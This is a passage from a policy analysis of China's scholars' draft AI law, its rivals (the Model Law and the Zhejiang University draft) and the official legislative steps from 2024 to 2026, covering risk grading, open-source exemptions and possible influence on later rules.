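AI Safety in China called the criteria for critical AI vague, since the draft gives no figure for a foundation model's computing power, parameters or use. A company could not tell in advance whether its model would count as critical. At the symposium, Zhou Hui of the Model Law team similarly objected to risk grading in general, arguing that unclear standards would disrupt companies' plans and raise their costs. The team therefore preferred a negative list.

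The Model Law has a similar gap, however. According to Zhou, version 2.0 requires providers outside the negative list to register once they reach "a certain" number of users, but Zhou gives no number.

Zhang answered that regulators should adjust the grades as the technology changes, as Article 61 requires. Xu and Zhang Limei support this flexibility and criticise the EU's risk levels as too static. They give the example of self-driving cars, which may be high-risk today but may become low-risk as the technology and roads improve.

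This is a good reason not to fix a permanent number in a statute, but the drafters could have included a starting figure and let regulators revise it. The EU AI Act does this for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can change the figure.

### Open source and general AI

The exclusion of free, open-source AI is harder to defend. It would let a developer give away a model of any size without the yearly assessment, the emergency plan or any other duty in the law. Han argues that the provider of an open model cannot control later uses. That is a reason to limit the provider's liability for what other people do, but not to excuse the provider from testing the model before release. Zhou's essay describes a narrower rule in the Model Law, under which providers of free, open-source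 AI could receive reduced liability or an exemption on certain conditions.

The wording is also unclear. Han proposed excluding the act of providing free, open-source AI, but Article 95 excludes the AI itself. A company that put a free model inside a paid medical service might argue that the law did not apply. But Article 90 makes businesses that build on foundation models liable for unlawful use, which suggests that it would. Article 90 also protects providers of open-source foundation models from shared liability, a protection they would hardly need if Article 95 already exempted them. The drafters may have been thinking of open-source models that are not free, but they did not explain the overlap.

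Article 77 requires developers of general AI to ensure that it is safe and trustworthy through "value alignment and other technical means". Value alignment means making a system follow human values and intentions. Developers must also assess the system regularly and report the results to the regulator. AI Safety in China took this as evidence that the drafters had some concern about the risks of the most advanced AI.

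Article 94 defines general AI as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in multiple fields, with no comparison to human ability, so the provision could arguably cover many ordinary chatbots. The provision does not specify whose values developers should use or how a regulator would judge whether alignment had succeeded. The symposium does not clarify either point, because Yang and Zheng only include general AI in their lists of special uses.

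A large foundation model could need an assessment before launch under Article 42, another each year as critical AI under Article 54, and regular assessments as general AI under Article 77. No article allows one assessment to replace another. Cheng had asked for a unified system of assessment and review to reduce duplication.

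## What happened to the draft after its release

The scholars' draft seems to exist in only one version. A search of Chinese news for Zhang Linghan and the AI law turns up no second version, annotated edition or book by the drafting group, though a news search could easily miss a book or a journal supplement.

### A revision by the rival team

MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (3 April 2025) described an "updated academic proposal" for an AI law. The proposal recommended clearer fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models and a stronger safe harbor for providers of generative AI. (A safe harbor protects a company from liability for infringement if it meets certain conditions.) It also covered risks from AI in medicine and finance. MLex's public summary does not name the drafters, so a reader who remembered MLex's story about Zhang's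 group a year earlier could take the proposal for the second version of that group's draft.

The proposal in the MLex story was almost certainly the Model Law. Yang Xingfang's *智能向善的新解法* (2025), an article in the state-run newspaper Legal Daily, reports that version 3.0 came out on 29 March 2025, five days before the story. The published summary of the English edition, Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, mentions a safe harbor for generative AI and rules on open source. It doesn't mention medicine or finance, but it would be quite a coincidence if two groups had updated their proposals in the same week and both had worked on a safe harbor. The edition lists 30 authors, none from Zhang's group.

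At the Beihang symposium in May 2024, Zhang referred to a chapter of the scholars' draft on "individual" rights, but the English translation titles it "Users' Rights and Interests". The difference could come from a variant Chinese text or a loose paraphrase. Zhang's word arguably suits the chapter better, because the chapter does not protect only users. Under Article 35, for example, anyone whose rights an AI product may significantly affect can ask for an explanation.

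### The English translation

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published its translation on 2 May 2024, less than seven weeks after the release. The translation made the whole text available to foreign analysts, but CSET presented it misleadingly. Its web page introduces the text as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which sounds like an early version of the government's bill. The English title, "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", adds to the confusion because it sounds as if scholars were asked to comment on the draft, when they had written it themselves. The seven authors' names would correct the mistake, but they are in the PDF and not on the web page.

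The confusion carried over into AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies that reproduces the translation. Its entry gives "Scholars' Draft" as an alternative name, but also describes the text as proposed by an "authority" that the database does not track by name. A researcher using the database to count proposed AI laws by country could easily count this one as a Chinese government bill. The editors also marked the document as especially important or interesting.

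The law firms and newsletters that covered the draft in 2024 mostly got its status right, and used it as a clue to what Chinese experts wanted. Copyright specialists writing in English have used Article 24 and the Model Law's equivalent provision to discuss how China might treat training data. In its introduction, CSET also highlights copyright, together with liability for misuse and the ownership of AI-assisted work. CSET writes that the draft allows training on copyrighted material "in most cases", although Article 24 sets conditions and nobody knows how often developers would meet them. It leaves out the chapter on promoting the industry, which is closest to Zhang's main argument.

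### The official bill, 2024 to 2026

The government was in less of a hurry than the scholars. According to Geopolitechs, in the July 2024 speech in which he put existing law and short statutes first, the legislative official Wang Hongyu gave fair use in model training as an example of a problem that legal or judicial interpretation could address. Such an interpretation would make Article 24 of the scholars' draft unnecessary, or at least less urgent. Wang still saw a place for a general AI law. He said it should deal with common and fundamental questions, and leave risk grading, qualifications and liability in particular fields to be coordinated with special legislation.

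Pressure for a full statute continued. The June 2025 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that several deputies to the National People's Congress had submitted motions for an AI law. The legislature's action that year was closer to Wang's approach. According to the digest's October 2025 issue, it amended the Cybersecurity Law and added a clause on promoting AI safety and development.

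The next clear step came on 11 May 2026, when the State Council and the NPC Standing Committee published their yearly plans. Chen Lei's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview article in Legal Daily, quotes both. The State Council promised to speed up work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI and on separate laws for data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply chains and important uses of AI. The Standing Committee told the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review if circumstances allowed.

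This was stronger than the 2024 plans, in which the Standing Committee had listed AI only as a topic for research. But "comprehensive legislation" is a vague term, and could mean one statute or a set of them. Officials didn't settle the question in the following months:

- On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's planning agency, promised to speed up work on the "AI Law" (人工智能法), according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026).
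- On 2 November Beijing News reported a call from Yang Xiangbin, a justice ministry official, for progress on "AI-related legislation", which is vaguer.
- On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, and again on separate laws for data, computing power, algorithms and key uses.

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported Wang Ruomeng's statement, noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI. No official draft had become public by early December. In July 2024, Geopolitechs forecast that a law was at least two to three years away, and that has been correct so far. If the State Council submitted a bill in January 2027 and the readings took the usual six to fourteen months, it would pass between July 2027 and March 2028.

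The NDRC's two statements may mean that it now has a leading role in writing the bill, but agencies often talk at press conferences about work they share with others.

### One law now, or separate laws first

In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at CASS, defended the slower route of passing laws for particular fields first and writing a unified AI law when conditions are ripe. Industries use AI in very different ways, so a law that tries to cover all of them may end up as a list of empty principles. Meanwhile, court cases, local rules and pilot schemes can supply experience for the national law. Zhi would wait until lawmakers understand how the technology develops, how industry uses it and how well the present rules work.

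The local part of this plan is already under way. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the official magazine Liaowang, describes local AI legislation as exploratory work for later safety regulation.

Zhi's conditions are reasonable, but they are hard to use as a test. AI keeps changing, so someone could argue every year that lawmakers don't understand it well enough. Zhi also wants to give the ministry-level rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment a higher legal rank, and to clarify the liability of developers, providers and users. The legislature could do this through several statutes, but each would need its own definitions and a place in a crowded legislative schedule.

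The case for a single AI law now rests mainly on the problems that courts and companies have without one. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the *South China Morning Post*, reports experts' warnings that the lack of a unified framework is hampering efforts to deal with a growing number of disputes. The article's leading example fits this argument poorly, because the court could decide the case under existing law. A financial technology company in Hangzhou told an employee that AI could do the job, and dismissed the employee for refusing a demotion and a pay cut. The court ruled against the company because replacing a worker to save money was not a "material change in objective circumstances", a legal test for dismissal.

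Other problems need an AI law. A court can interpret the rules on dismissal or negligence, but it can't create a national register of powerful models or require a safety assessment before launch. Ministries can impose some of these duties by regulation, as they did for generative AI, but that leaves the rules as fragmented as before.

Dai Xin of Peking University, whom Legal Daily interviewed alongside Zhi, wanted the legislation to focus on a framework setting out which values and interests the whole industry must take seriously, who decides what, and by which procedure. This is fairly close to the "general provisions" that Zhang Linghan proposed in 2024. Zhang's current view is unclear, since no statement by Zhang from the 2026 debate has surfaced. Judging by the 2024 writings, Zhang and Zhi agree that AI needs both general and special rules, and disagree mostly about which should come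 first.

The debate doesn't divide neatly by institution. Zhi and Zhou Hui both work at CASS, and Zhou's team has now written three versions of a comprehensive law. Shi Jianzhong, vice president of Zhang's university, also wanted an AI law, mainly to promote development, according to MLex's *Chinese legal scholar calls for AI Law to boost development* (2024). Shi suggested different systems for pre-training data and for the application stage.

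### The Zhejiang University draft

The scholars' draft gained another competitor on 24 September 2026, when Zhejiang University presented version 1.0 of its own "expert suggestion draft" in Hangzhou. Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) describes in detail how the team worked; no comparable account is available for Zhang's group. The Zhejiang team spent nearly half a year on the text, revised it in five rounds and cut it from 174 articles to 99, in eight chapters. It visited more than 20 companies and exchanged views with ministries, which the report does not name. At the same time, it studied two local regulations for Hangzhou.

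The draft's main idea comes from Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's Digital Rule of Law Institute. Sun argues that risk depends less on how powerful a system is than on a mismatch between the system and its task. The draft therefore grades three things separately:

| What is graded | Levels |
|---|---|
| Ability to act (能) | Assistance, limited automation, high automation, autonomous execution |
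| Cognitive maturity (智) | Basic, general, higher, highly controlled |
| Impact of the task (事) | Low, general, high |

The first grade depends on factors such as a system's autonomy and the tools it may use. The second covers accuracy, reliability, the ability to spot abnormal inputs and the conditions for a human to take over. The third depends on who could be harmed, how badly, and whether the damage is reversible. Tasks affecting life, liberty, jobs, education or court decisions are presumed to be high-impact, and some uses are forbidden regardless of their grades.

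Sun gives the example of a system that can carry out operations continuously but can't reliably recognise an abnormal situation. If the task affects people's physical safety, the system's fixed risk category is not enough to decide whether to use it. The owner of a weak system can still use it for easier work.

Under the scholars' draft, a foundation model that passed the threshold would be critical AI even if a particular customer used it only to tidy up meeting notes. The Zhejiang draft would require an assessment of a specific version for a specific use in a specific environment, and a new assessment when any of these changed. This is more precise, but a model with thousands of uses could need many assessments. This approach also shifts attention away from dangers in the model itself, such as a capability that criminals could exploit in any setting.

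Sun admits that the team still has to decide how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how an assessment should affect liability under existing law. Companies and judges would most need these details. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that the draft tries to address companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Cheng Ying had raised the complaints about duplication and small firms at the Beihang symposium more than two years earlier.

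### Did any of the draft become law?

Several binding or proposed rules since March 2024 resemble parts of the scholars' draft. No available account credits the draft, so the only evidence of its influence is these similarities, most of which have a simpler explanation.

Article 48 of the draft would require labels on deepfakes, but its overlap with the 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content is weak evidence of influence, because the 2022 deep synthesis rules already required such labels. After the 2025 measures were released, Zhang wrote an article analysing them, which the newsletter Geopolitechs recommended to its readers. Zhang's part in regulatory consultations makes some influence on official thinking plausible, but the newsletter doesn't connect that role to the measures or to the 96-article draft.

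On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on how judges should handle AI disputes, which matches the draft more closely. In CCTV News's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, says that the opinion protects open-source providers from liability because they give their work away and can't control what others do with it. Han Xuzhi had used almost the same argument for excluding open-source AI from the scholars' draft. However, the Model Law also offers open-source providers relief, and the argument is easy to think of independently.

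The court also made liability depend on fault. The draft does roughly the same for ordinary AI, but fault is the normal starting point of Chinese tort law. Shen's account does not mention the draft's more distinctive rule, under which a provider of critical AI must prove that it was not at fault. The opinion divides compensation for accidents involving driver assistance among the driver, manufacturer and seller according to their responsibility, or equally if nobody can work out the shares. The draft had left that question open, so the court can't have taken the answer from it.

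Hangzhou's draft regulation on the AI industry also partly matches the Scholars' Draft. Huang Jiahuan's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026) reports that it has a full chapter on open source, an exemption from liability for open-source data and a moderate extension of fair use for training data. Zhejiang University's team was studying Hangzhou's regulations while it wrote its own draft, and is a more likely source of ideas than the Scholars' Draft group, which was based mostly in other cities. Copyright is a matter of national law, so a city has little power to change it.

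At the national level, scholars still disagree about the policy behind Article 24. In July 2026 Hu Kaizhong, a law professor and deputy director of a research centre under the National Copyright Administration, argued that most AI training in China does not qualify as fair use. MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* (2026) describes his argument as a direct challenge to a position AI developers increasingly take.

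The rival scholars may have borrowed more from the draft than the government did. Zhou and colleagues say that version 3.0 of the Model Law introduces clauses on end-user rights, and the scholars' draft had devoted a chapter to those rights a year earlier. But the clauses may instead have come from the privacy law, which both teams knew well and which already gives people rights to information and explanations.

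An official bill would make it easier to judge whether the scholars' draft had any influence, if readers compare the unusual provisions. The draft would be a plausible source if the bill gave companies seven working days to register a critical system, or offered leniency to developers who commit crimes but have good compliance systems. Matching maximum fines would not be evidence of influence, because those figures come from the privacy law.
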